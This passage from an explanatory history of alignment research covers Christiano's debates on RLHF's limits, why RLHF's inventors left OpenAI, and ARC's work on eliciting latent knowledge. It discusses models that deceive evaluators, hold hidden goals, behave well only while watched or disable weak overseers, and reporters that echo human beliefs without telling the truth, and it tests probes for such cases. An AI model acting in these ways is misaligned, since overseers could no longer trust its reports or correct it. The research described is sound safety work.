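- A model can earn a high reward by deceiving or replacing the people who give it.
- Even a perfect reward does not determine what goal the model acquires. Natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, but humans did not adopt that as their goal, and they invented contraception.
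- Developers have to train a model under conditions where its mistakes are survivable. The resulting alignment must then hold under conditions where they are not.

Better evaluators could reduce rating errors and make deception harder. They would do much less to control what goal the model learns or how it behaves when it moves from safe to dangerous conditions. If Yudkowsky is right about either problem, debate and recursive reward modeling have the same flaw as RLHF.

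Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepted much of this. He thought there was probably no reward function he would be happy to have an arbitrarily smart AI optimize as hard as possible. He also agreed that very different motives could produce the same good behavior in training. He was most optimistic about using a reward that "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained".

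Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about the move to dangerous conditions. Yudkowsky expected alignment to have to survive a drastic jump in intelligence, whereas Christiano expected developers to keep training as intelligence gradually increased. At each stage, the most capable aligned system would help supervise one that was only slightly more capable. Like a proof by induction, this approach depends on its first case, so the first system must already be aligned. Those on Yudkowsky's side doubt that it would be, because a learning process strong enough to produce that system may also be strong enough to produce hidden goals.

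Christiano also considered natural selection a weak analogy, since developers can deliberately shape what a model learns. He preferred to compare training with animal breeding. He thought that if people had bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, humans would quite likely have those traits across the current range of human ability, and that the process might break down only far beyond that range. Breeding is a fairer comparison because developers do select for the traits they want, but a capable model, unlike an animal, may be able to work out what its developers are looking for and act accordingly.

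### Christiano's exchange with Gabriel Alfour

On December 11, 2022, Christiano debated these questions in writing with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Christiano began with a simple plan in which developers take a random sample of a planning model's decisions and people evaluate them with help from a supervising model. If the evaluations give a low reward to any action the planner knows people would reject on reflection, training should favor a planner that is trying to act well.

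Christiano thought the plan could fail for the same two reasons that had worried him since 2015: the evaluations might not be good enough, and the planner might behave well only during training. The supervising model was meant to address only the first problem.

Alfour replied with a thought experiment. The people and the supervisor can foresee a plan's effects only one day ahead, and the planner learns to avoid plans that go wrong within a day. The planner then gains the ability to plan years ahead and proposes a plan that will go wrong much later, and the evaluators approve it.

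Christiano objected that this left out how the planner had gained the ability and why the supervisor had not. In his version, the supervisor is an extra output of the same network, so both learn from the same data. If the planner is about to use a calculator, for example, the supervisor can help people decide beforehand whether that is risky, and both then receive the result. Any process that taught the planner to look years ahead could teach the supervisor to do the same.

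This is a good answer to the claim that the supervisor would lack the necessary knowledge, but it does not show that the supervisor would use that knowledge to answer honestly. Christiano acknowledged this gap and said his research focused on cases where the planner implicitly understands a plan's consequences but the supervisor's answers do not reflect that understanding.

Alfour's deeper worry was that the planner would become part of a larger system. It might store notes on the internet, use tools and make discoveries that changed how it worked, much as language and writing changed what people pursue. The larger system could then develop in ways neither the planner nor the supervisor had foreseen.

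Christiano called this passing the buck. If aligning an AI is hard only because it will build or join another system that is hard to align, someone still has to explain why that system is hard to align. He expected later AI systems to be better than people at handling such changes. He suggested that if people had feared writing's effect on human values before it was invented, they would have done best to leave their descendants in a good position to deal with it.

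He did concede that RLHF, adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to make a model fail) and interpretability would not help with the risk Alfour described. He agreed that a network with something as simple as pencil and paper could, in principle, reason in ways that differed from anything inside the network. The combination could disempower humanity even though the network contained no representation of that outcome, so a probe would have nothing to detect. Alfour's objection therefore applies both to methods that extend RLHF and to those that break with it.

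### The premise that divides them

Christiano and his critics agree that a fixed evaluator would eventually fail, but they disagree about whether an evaluator can improve as fast as the model. Christiano thinks it can, because developers can train both in small steps on the same data. His critics expect large gains in ability to come from outside that process.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, applied this argument to reporters in July 2022. Most of humanity's recent gains in knowledge came from culture rather than genes, and he expected an AI to make similar gains without further training. A reporter might then no longer be able to interpret the model. Soares compared this to researchers scanning animals' brains throughout evolution. They might learn to decode what mammals and then primates see, but then find their tools of little use once humans began reasoning about abstract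 mathematics.

Christiano responded that developers would update the reporter after each small training step. He had also considered several ways a model might gain abilities outside training and found real problems, but none that ruled out the approach. He asked for a specific description of the thinking that would defeat a reporter. His critics can reply that describing the danger precisely may be the hardest part of the problem, so the lack of an example is only weak evidence of safety. But without an example, researchers have little to test a proposed solution against.

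Experiments can test part of the premise. Christiano suggested giving a model a deliberately weak overseer and watching whether it behaves well until it can disable the overseer. He thought language models complicated this test because they absorb a lot of implicit human supervision from their training text. A method that relies on human evaluators might therefore work in every such experiment and fail only when models exceed human ability. Models may also recognize the experiment. In November 2026, Christiano said that AI systems were already adjusting their behavior to what they believed an evaluator was looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

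In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano says he now expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This is broadly consistent with what he wrote in 2022, that no existing plan was very likely to work without a lot of revision.

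There may be much less time for revision than Christiano then expected. He sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year. He had told Alfour that faster AI would speed up work on solutions as well as the problem, and he still hopes that AI systems will find a way to align their successors. But people would have to judge that work too, and they would have less time to find out whether their evaluators had kept up.

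## Who left OpenAI, where they went and what they did next

It is easy to confirm that the inventors of RLHF left OpenAI. A common explanation is that they had lost faith in RLHF, but their leaving the company doesn't establish that. Comparing the reasons they gave with the work they did next helps to test this explanation.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* had three authors at OpenAI: Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown, who later led the engineering of GPT-3. All three left around the start of 2021. Their departures are the best evidence for the common story. Leike, one of the DeepMind authors, moved to OpenAI as they were leaving.

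| Person | Part in developing RLHF | Move | Work after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Started the team that applied it to language models | OpenAI to DeepMind, 2019 | Language models, including a chatbot trained with RLHF |
| Dario Amodei | Managed Christiano and co-wrote the main papers | OpenAI to Anthropic, 2020–21 | Running a company that trains its models with RLHF and related methods |
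| Paul Christiano | Led much of the early work | OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center, 2021 | Theory |
| Jan Leike | Co-wrote the 2017 paper at DeepMind | DeepMind to OpenAI, 2021 | Leading the alignment team |

### Irving takes RLHF to DeepMind

Irving left for DeepMind more than a year before the others. At the time, DeepMind was training agents in virtual worlds and paid little attention to GPT-2, according to *What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who worked at both companies. Irving knew that OpenAI already had much larger models. He could not say so explicitly, but he urged his new colleagues to catch up. He also rewrote an argument he had made at OpenAI under the title "Language Is Enough". DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thought language was of limited value to a system with no experience of the physical world. Irving replied that people have that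 experience, and that what they write already contains their knowledge of the world.

In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Hassabis later said he had expected Sparrow to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy", but that RLHF turned out to be necessary for a real chatbot.

Irving therefore changed employers and took the method with him. He also kept working on debate.

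### Amodei's changing account

*Organizational update from OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2020) announced on December 29 that Amodei, the company's vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. OpenAI had launched its first commercial product, paid access to its language models, earlier that year. Amodei told his coworkers that they all shared the goal of safe AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he looked forward to working with the new group.

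The project became Anthropic. Its founders included Amodei's sister Daniela, Brown, Olah and Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director. According to a 2025 profile of Amodei in the newsletter Big Technology, the company's early plan was to build leading language models, adopt safety practices that would put pressure on other companies to follow, and publish what it learned, except for the models' core technical details.

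Amodei has explained the split several times, with a different emphasis each time. In a 2023 Fortune interview, *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI*, he said that his group had held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues: that models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that this alone would not give a model its values. The group's members trusted one another and wanted to work together on that basis.

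The second belief is a reason to want a method such as RLHF, and Amodei had acted on it at OpenAI. *What just happened?* quotes Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which reports that he said in 2019 he wanted a language model strong enough for people to give it feedback and discuss human values with it. According to the essay, this was a large part of his case for building GPT-2 and GPT-3. Irving supported the strategy and Christiano opposed it internally. So before the split, the RLHF developers disagreed with one another over how quickly to build larger models.

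Big Technology reports that Amodei's group and OpenAI's leaders fought over when to release models, how to deploy them, whom to employ and how to present the company to the public, and that the two sides came to dislike each other intensely. Amodei led the GPT-3 project, which used more than half of OpenAI's computing power, but he did not control these decisions. Clark recalled that the group spent half its time trying to convince other people. Big Technology also reports that some colleagues saw Amodei's emphasis on safety as an attempt to take control of the company.

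In a June 2026 Bloomberg Originals interview (*The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman*, 2026), Amodei said that the two sides had disagreed about safety but that this "alone is not sufficient to leave". He said it mattered more that he no longer trusted the people he worked for and thought they were dishonest about their motives. The Decoder also reports that he left over trust, not technical disagreements. Business Today (2026) blurred this distinction when it introduced the interview by saying that concerns about safety and governance had led him and others to found Anthropic.

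By 2023 Amodei was running one of OpenAI's main competitors, and his criticism grew harsher over time, so these interviews are weak evidence about which side behaved better. They are more useful for judging whether he left because RLHF was failing. If he had, he would have had a good commercial reason to say so, since Anthropic was promoting an alternative. In the Fortune interview he did criticize RLHF, saying that a model trained on the combined ratings of a thousand people cannot explain its answers by pointing to a principle. But he was comparing two products, and he did not give this as a reason for leaving.

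### Christiano's return to theory

Christiano left at the end of January 2021. In his *AMA* that spring, someone asked why several people had left OpenAI at about the same time. He replied that he had mainly wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and that OpenAI was not the best place for it. He said he had always expected to return to that work, and would probably have left earlier if Irving's departure had not put him in charge of the alignment team.

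He also said it was not a complete coincidence that he left when others did. Many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had gone, so he had less to gain by staying. The departures had also disrupted safety work at the company, and he thought it was a good time to change his team's management, although he admitted he might be rationalizing.

He nevertheless recommended OpenAI to researchers who wanted to align the most advanced models of the day. He gave two reasons for valuing this work:

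- Alignment might turn out not to be especially hard, and developers might still fail by doing a poor job under pressure. Teams with practical experience were the best protection against that.
- If alignment did require big new ideas, the same teams would be needed to test them and put them into use.

Christiano began working on a different part of the alignment problem in 2021, but his views suggest that he had not given up on training models with human feedback. He had spent much of his time at OpenAI trying to establish a team for this kind of work. He had never had faith in RLHF, so losing faith in it can't explain the change.

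He founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and at first was its only researcher. He was optimistic that theory would produce big improvements within a few years and that leading AI companies would adopt them. In the same online discussion, he gave roughly even odds that researchers could find a training method that looked on paper as if it should work for powerful AI. Most people around him thought this was much less likely, which helps explain why he was willing to leave experimental work for theory. ARC's early research was on eliciting latent knowledge.

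People are often reluctant to criticize a former employer, especially one where friends still work. *What just happened?* argues that Christiano should have criticized OpenAI publicly while he was there, and reports finding no example of him doing so. His favorable comments about the company in 2021 may therefore not give his full opinion. His views on RLHF are easier to trust because they changed little after he left.

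He had doubts about the effects of alignment research. When another participant asked him to suppose his work had turned out to be bad for the world, he gave five possible explanations in rough order of plausibility. The last was that the techniques he called alignment had brought dangerous AI closer, either because developers needed them to build influential systems or because they made such systems more rewarding to build. Worrying that RLHF might work too well commercially is almost the opposite of losing faith in it.

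### How much of the alignment team left

*Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (Hilton, 2022) disputes the belief that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. When the split happened, the main alignment group was the Reflection team, which had written the 2020 summarization paper. By Hilton's count, four of the team's seven members were still at OpenAI in August 2022 and none worked at Anthropic. Jacob Hilton, who co-authored the study of reward model overoptimization, worked at OpenAI at the time, and Altman and Murati reviewed a draft of his post.

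Hilton counted interpretability separately. Olah had led that research, and most of it stopped when he left, although several of his team stayed at OpenAI and moved to other work. Hilton estimated that the company had about 30 alignment researchers by then, compared with 100 people working on capabilities and 15 on policy. The rise from seven to 30 overstates the growth because the 30 includes alignment researchers across the whole company.

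Two people replied that the count was accurate but misleading. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Hilton had published the post, said many people had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety but worked in other roles, including engineering. As he understood it, this group disagreed strongly with the company's leaders, mostly about safety. He said that when Amodei left, he took a substantial number of engineers and researchers with him, and other people concerned about safety became less hopeful about doing safety research at OpenAI. Some went to Redwood Research, and others, like Christiano, set up on their own. Habryka stressed that he had not seen these events from the inside and might be wrong about them.

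Howie Lempel, of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, pointed out that the count gave every member equal weight, though the team had lost its leader, Christiano. It had also lost Dario and Daniela Amodei, two senior people who did not count as members. Dario had led OpenAI's AI safety team before his promotion and co-wrote the summarization paper, and Daniela had overseen the safety and policy teams. Lempel also listed Olah, the technical safety researcher Tom Henighan and several members of the policy team.

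The share who had left depends on who is counted. Three of Hilton's seven had left (43%). Adding the two Amodeis, Olah and Henighan raises this to seven of 11 (64%), and four of those who left had gone to Anthropic. But the second figure is biased upwards because it adds only people who left and none of the safety researchers outside the team who stayed. Lempel warned that he had not listed new arrivals as carefully as departures, and that he did not know why any of these people had gone.

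In the online discussion *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, people recorded the departures as they learned of them. A later commenter gave a still higher estimate, that 90% of the people mentioned there had ended up at Anthropic. That group includes Leike, who was arriving at OpenAI when the discussion began, so the figure reflects where safety researchers eventually went more than it reflects the split.

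Habryka and Lempel are probably right that OpenAI lost much of its safety leadership, but Hilton's count is more informative about RLHF's role in the split. The Reflection team worked on RLHF every day, and none of its members joined the new company. They should have been among the most likely to join if disappointment with the method had caused the split.

Hilton soon added a note to his post saying that the number did not give a complete picture. He later regretted mentioning Anthropic, since he had only wanted to show that OpenAI could still do alignment research. In March 2026 he added that many of his claims no longer held, and warned readers that OpenAI's leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements. He still roughly stood by a 2024 retrospective on how accurate the claims had been when he made them, although his views had become somewhat more negative.

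### Anthropic's first alignment papers

Anthropic's early research is the most direct evidence of whether its founders had rejected RLHF. The company's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), described an attempt to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. It argued that earlier alignment researchers had mostly studied narrow systems or theory because general and highly capable models did not exist, and that large language models had changed this.

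The paper focused on the part of RLHF in which a model learns from human comparisons. It found that models trained to rank answers did much better than models trained to imitate good ones, and that their advantage often grew with model size. In 2022 Anthropic applied the full procedure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extending the work its founders had done at OpenAI. The researchers updated both the reward model and the policy about once a week, using fresh human comparisons.

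Later that year, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which gives a model a written set of principles. Amodei told Fortune that the model answers a question, a second copy judges whether the answer follows the principles, and training then adjusts the model. He thought this worked better than RLHF on delicate questions, where human raters may reward a model for refusing to answer because a refusal is at least harmless. The original method extended RLHF, still using human comparisons to teach helpfulness but using AI feedback (RLAIF) to teach harmlessness.

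By the end of 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all published language models trained with RLHF to follow instructions or hold conversations. People who had worked together at OpenAI led the work at all three, so the departures had spread the method. *What just happened?* complains that alignment researchers carried RLHF to every leading company while the better oversight that was supposed to follow never really came. The second half of that complaint is too strong, since OpenAI went on to train critic models and DeepMind ran experiments with debate, though only years later. But the complaint describes what the researchers did in 2021 and 2022 much more accurately than the story of a revolt against RLHF does.

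### Later moves

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic in August 2024. He had developed the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for RLHF, and Christiano believes Schulman's team built ChatGPT. In a note to colleagues, reproduced in *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*, Schulman said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He said that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to it. Leike, who also went to Anthropic, had said nearly the opposite when he resigned from OpenAI that May.

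Schulman's note only partly fits the common story, because Anthropic also trained models with reinforcement learning and he left after about six months. *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup* (Goldman, 2025) reported his move to the company later known as Thinking Machines Lab. Murati had taken charge of research, product and partnerships at OpenAI when Amodei left in 2020, and had since left as well.

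Irving and Christiano both went into government. Irving joined the UK's AI Security Institute, where he became chief scientist and kept working on debate. Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and worked on evaluating advanced models and reducing their risks.

In September 2026, Christiano returned to OpenAI as a full member of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to the Foundation's announcement, he also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported, less precisely, that he was joining both boards.

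Christiano wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he asked people to judge developers by behavior and results that outsiders could verify. He kept his advisory post at CAISI, where he must stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

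## Eliciting latent knowledge

A capable model may have information that its overseers lack. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the model to report that information, even when nobody could detect a false report. Christiano made it the early focus of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A solution would let an overseer ask a model directly whether a plan had a hidden flaw, without relying on a debater or an assistant to find it.

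### The diamond, the vault and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrated the problem with an AI that guards a diamond. The vault has a camera and a large number of devices for stopping thieves, which only the AI knows how to operate. The AI chooses its actions in three steps:

1. A network called the predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
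2. Another model, trained on human judgments, scores how good the predicted video looks.
3. A search procedure compares many sequences of actions and carries out one that scores well.

The search might find a sequence of actions that lets a thief take the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must have computed that the camera would be filming a picture. This knowledge is latent, meaning it affects the network's computation but does not appear in its output.

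Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but a more powerful search might get around those too. Christiano and his co-authors thought it unnecessarily dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it. They wanted to add a reporter that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and they can tell what happened. They hoped it would then answer honestly in hard cases too.

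### Two reporters with the same training answers

Training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A direct translator gives the diamond's location according to the predictor's model of the world. A human simulator uses only the video and the actions, and outputs what a person who saw them would believe.

| Case | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trap stops the thief | Safe | Safe | Safe |
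| The thief carries the diamond out in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| The thief clumsily covers the camera and takes the diamond | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| The thief takes the diamond after undetectable tampering | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

The training data contains only cases like the first three. Both reporters answer all of these cases correctly and earn the same score, so the data does not favor the translator.

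More feedback of the same kind does not help. The reporters agree on easy cases, so adding more of them does not separate the translator from the simulator. If developers add hard cases, the person's answer is wrong, and training penalizes the translator for being right. For example, if people label 10,000 cases and make predictable mistakes in 1% of them, the translator disagrees with 100 labels, while a perfect simulator matches every one.

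Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalized this argument. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs as well as possible under all conditions will copy the evaluator's judgments. They also prove that if the evaluator is always right during training but would make mistakes elsewhere, a training method that does not favor one equally capable model over another may still produce a model that copies the evaluator.

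The second theorem proves that a dishonest result is possible, not that it is likely. Real training methods are more likely to produce some models than others that behave identically, and this may happen to favor honest ones. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal computation. Friedl and colleagues make the problem too easy in another respect, by assuming that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. A person thinks of a diamond as inside or outside the vault, whereas a predictor might only represent what is at each point in space.

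### Proposing strategies and breaking them

ARC's researchers treated the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a situation in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The situation may be unlikely, but it has to be coherent, and the reporter's answer has to be clearly wrong. The builder then either finds a flaw in the counterexample or proposes another method.

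In one strategy, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 software flaws in the camera. The operator uses flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer, so training favors the translator.

The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter matches the operator's labels but would still miss an attack that depended on physics nobody understands.

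The builder could try to close this gap by using AI assistants, trained with debate or amplification, to teach people the missing physics. ARC assumed for the sake of argument that those methods worked perfectly. The breaker answered that training a network to predict something may take much less compute than training an assistant to explain it. For example, a network might learn to predict how proteins fold with a fraction of the compute needed to train one that could also explain why. People with assistants would still understand less than the predictor had learned, and the reporter could learn to simulate those people. By 2021 Christiano thought the most severe difficulties were those that would remain even if both methods succeeded.

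A different strategy penalizes complicated reporters. A human simulator needs a model of how people think, while a translator only has to look up a few facts the predictor has already computed. A penalty on complexity should therefore favor the translator.

This fails if the predictor is large enough. If the predictor represents the world atom by atom, the translator needs a long set of rules to get from atoms to diamonds, and the rules may grow longer as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones. The simulator stays the same size, so at some point it becomes simpler than the translator. Penalizing computing time has a similar weakness, but Christiano and colleagues considered it more promising because a translator can reuse the predictor's work.

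In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. A proposal could win without solving the problem, but it generally had to survive the counterexamples ARC had already published. ARC then described new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

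| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward a reporter if its answers help a second AI | The reporter hides useful information in answers nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon |
| Penalize a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state changes slightly | The predictor stores facts as sentences, so adding the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
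| Compress the predictor's state until it no longer reveals what a person would see | The compression itself works by simulating a person |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | The predictor starts to use a second way of modeling the world, and simulating a person is easier than translating it |

In answer to Soares a few months later, Christiano said that developers could update a reporter after each small step of training. The last counterexample also weakens this answer, because small steps in training do not guarantee small changes in what an honest reporter has to learn.

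### Searching a network for the truth

While ARC worked on paper, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for knowledge in real models. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no human answers at all, so it gives a probe no human mistakes to copy. It has four steps:

1. Write each yes-or-no question as two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
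2. Run the model on both statements and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activations for all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". This mostly removes the effect of the word itself.
4. Train a small probe to turn the activations into a probability that each statement is true.

The probe learns by minimizing

loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

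where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities it gives to the "Yes" and "No" statements. The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two add up to 1. The second stops the probe from always answering 50%. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. In a test closer to ELK, the researchers put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models were not misled, so this result depends on a single model.

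Swapping 0.9 and 0.2 leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever interpretation was more accurate.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, found the deeper problem that truth is only one of countless properties that satisfy the formula. A probe can reach a loss of zero by tracking any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters. It only has to output 1 and 0 when the property is present, and 0 and 1 when it is absent.

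The proof does not show that training would find the wrong property, so the team also tested whether it does. They asked a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, whether movie reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's. This is close to the human simulator, since the method found what someone believed and not what was true. However, the prompts made Alice hard to ignore by describing her as an expert whose answers everyone copied. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the prompts repeated her opinion several times.

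*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the failure by noting that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, but the next most prominent difference may not be the one between true and false.

### Models with known lies and secrets

To test a method for ELK, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers even though it has the right ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. Each model answers correctly if the name "Alice" is in the prompt and makes a systematic mistake if the name is "Bob". On addition problems, for instance, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 23 + 41 = 74.

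The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This mimics an overseer who can check only easy answers and cannot trust the model on the rest. They measured how often a probe scored a true statement above a false one, where guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect probe would get 1.

| Probe | Score on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Trained on Bob's wrong answers | 0.53 |
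| Best probe trained on Alice's easy questions | 0.79 |
| Trained on correct answers and tested on Alice's hard questions | 0.87 |

The best probe recovered about 75% of the gap, compared with 54% for CCS. CCS recovered only 15% when the researchers trained it on every question, although being able to do this is supposed to be the advantage of a method without labels.

These results are encouraging for simple probes. Probes could recover the correct answer from the networks' middle layers even when the output was wrong. In later layers, they sometimes copied the model's output, so a developer has to choose the right layer. The test may also have been easier than the real problem. The researchers had trained each model to give correct answers for Alice, which may have kept those answers easy to extract, and most of the training changed only a small part of the network. When they retrained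 the whole network, the best probe recovered 69% of the gap, down from 76% on the same models.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to act on a secret, such as the user's gender or a hidden instruction, and to deny knowing it. An auditor model then tried to guess the secret using different elicitation methods. Because the researchers had chosen the secrets, they could score each guess.

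Secrets that researchers plant may be easier to find than knowledge a model acquires by itself. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) therefore studies models that already withhold information because of censorship. It also describes data for teaching honesty. For one dataset, researchers took replies in which a model had concealed its deceptive instructions and had a model rewrite them to admit the instructions. Such examples can show a model what an honest answer looks like, but researchers can create them only when they already know what the model is hiding.

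*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way around this limit. During training, the model learns to respond to evaluators of different quality, given a description of how good each one is. In deployment, developers ask it to respond as if to an ideal evaluator, in the hope that it will draw on knowledge that no real evaluator could have checked.

Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest had suggested a similar approach four years earlier, and the center had a counterexample. A model can learn what evaluators of quality 1 to 10 would say without learning the truth. If developers then ask for quality 1,000, which never occurred in training, they may get the mistakes of a slightly better evaluator or a meaningless answer. Researchers can measure how far such a method extends beyond its training evaluators only when they know the correct answers, so experiments can't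 show that it extends to questions nobody can answer.

### From reports to reasons

ARC's own research moved from a reporter's answers to the reasons behind a model's predictions. In mechanistic anomaly detection, developers first explain why the model predicts that the camera will show the diamond in ordinary cases. The explanation should involve the diamond, because the camera normally shows it when it is there. In a new case, they check whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a picture in front of the lens will make the camera show the diamond, the usual explanation no longer works, and the detector raises an alarm.

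The detector only has to detect when a familiar prediction has an unfamiliar cause, so nobody has to translate the predictor's concepts. It could still raise false alarms, since a new camera is an unfamiliar cause too. Mallen and colleagues tested a crude version that learned the network's normal internal activity on Alice's easy questions. It ranked one of Bob's hard questions as more unusual than one of Alice's about 95% of the time. But it measured only how unusual the activity was and did not explain it.

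A full version needs a definition of an explanation. Proofs would be ideal, but most properties of a large network are too hard to prove, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses heuristic arguments, which rest on reasonable assumptions that may turn out to be wrong. The most common assumption is that two quantities are independent unless someone has found a connection between them. ARC has described this work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, which uses proofs to check software.

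A summary of ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of why this could matter for safety. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the risk by testing the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ trials. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability from about 3 million trials and multiply the results.

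The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that, for any type of network, some method can estimate the average behavior from the network's weights at least as well as running the network on random inputs. ARC calls this central conjecture the matching sampling principle. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written in 2026 by an ARC researcher speaking for himself, reports an algorithm that does better than running them on random inputs for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, with random weights. The algorithm calculates statistics of each layer's activations from those of the layer before, until it reaches the output. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve on the algorithm, and has extended its methods to other problems that involve averages of random products.

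This is progress on a precise problem, but a network with random weights has no knowledge to elicit. A trained network has structure that breaks the independence assumption, and ARC says in the same post that it does not yet fully understand even one nontrivial example of such structure. ARC also calls anomaly detection optional and "mostly on the back burner", because nobody has stated the idea as a precise conjecture.

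Another objection is that finished weights might, in the worst case, be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If training could scramble a network in this way, no analysis of the finished weights would find a hidden aim. ARC's answer is to follow the network throughout training and record each structure as it forms.

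Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. *Returning to ARC* describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that every surprising pattern in a computation has an explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the pattern, and he gives this less than even odds. If both are right, developers could tell apart two models that behave identically in training by seeing whether one told the truth only when it believed it was being trained.

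A reply to the critique *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* defends the second bet by comparing it with ordinary training. Networks learn when to memorize separate facts and when to replace them with a general theory, though someone could once have doubted that they would. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because ordinary training has a clear measure of success, the error in a network's predictions, while ARC is still looking for an equally good measure of an explanation.

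### Whether the worst case is the right test

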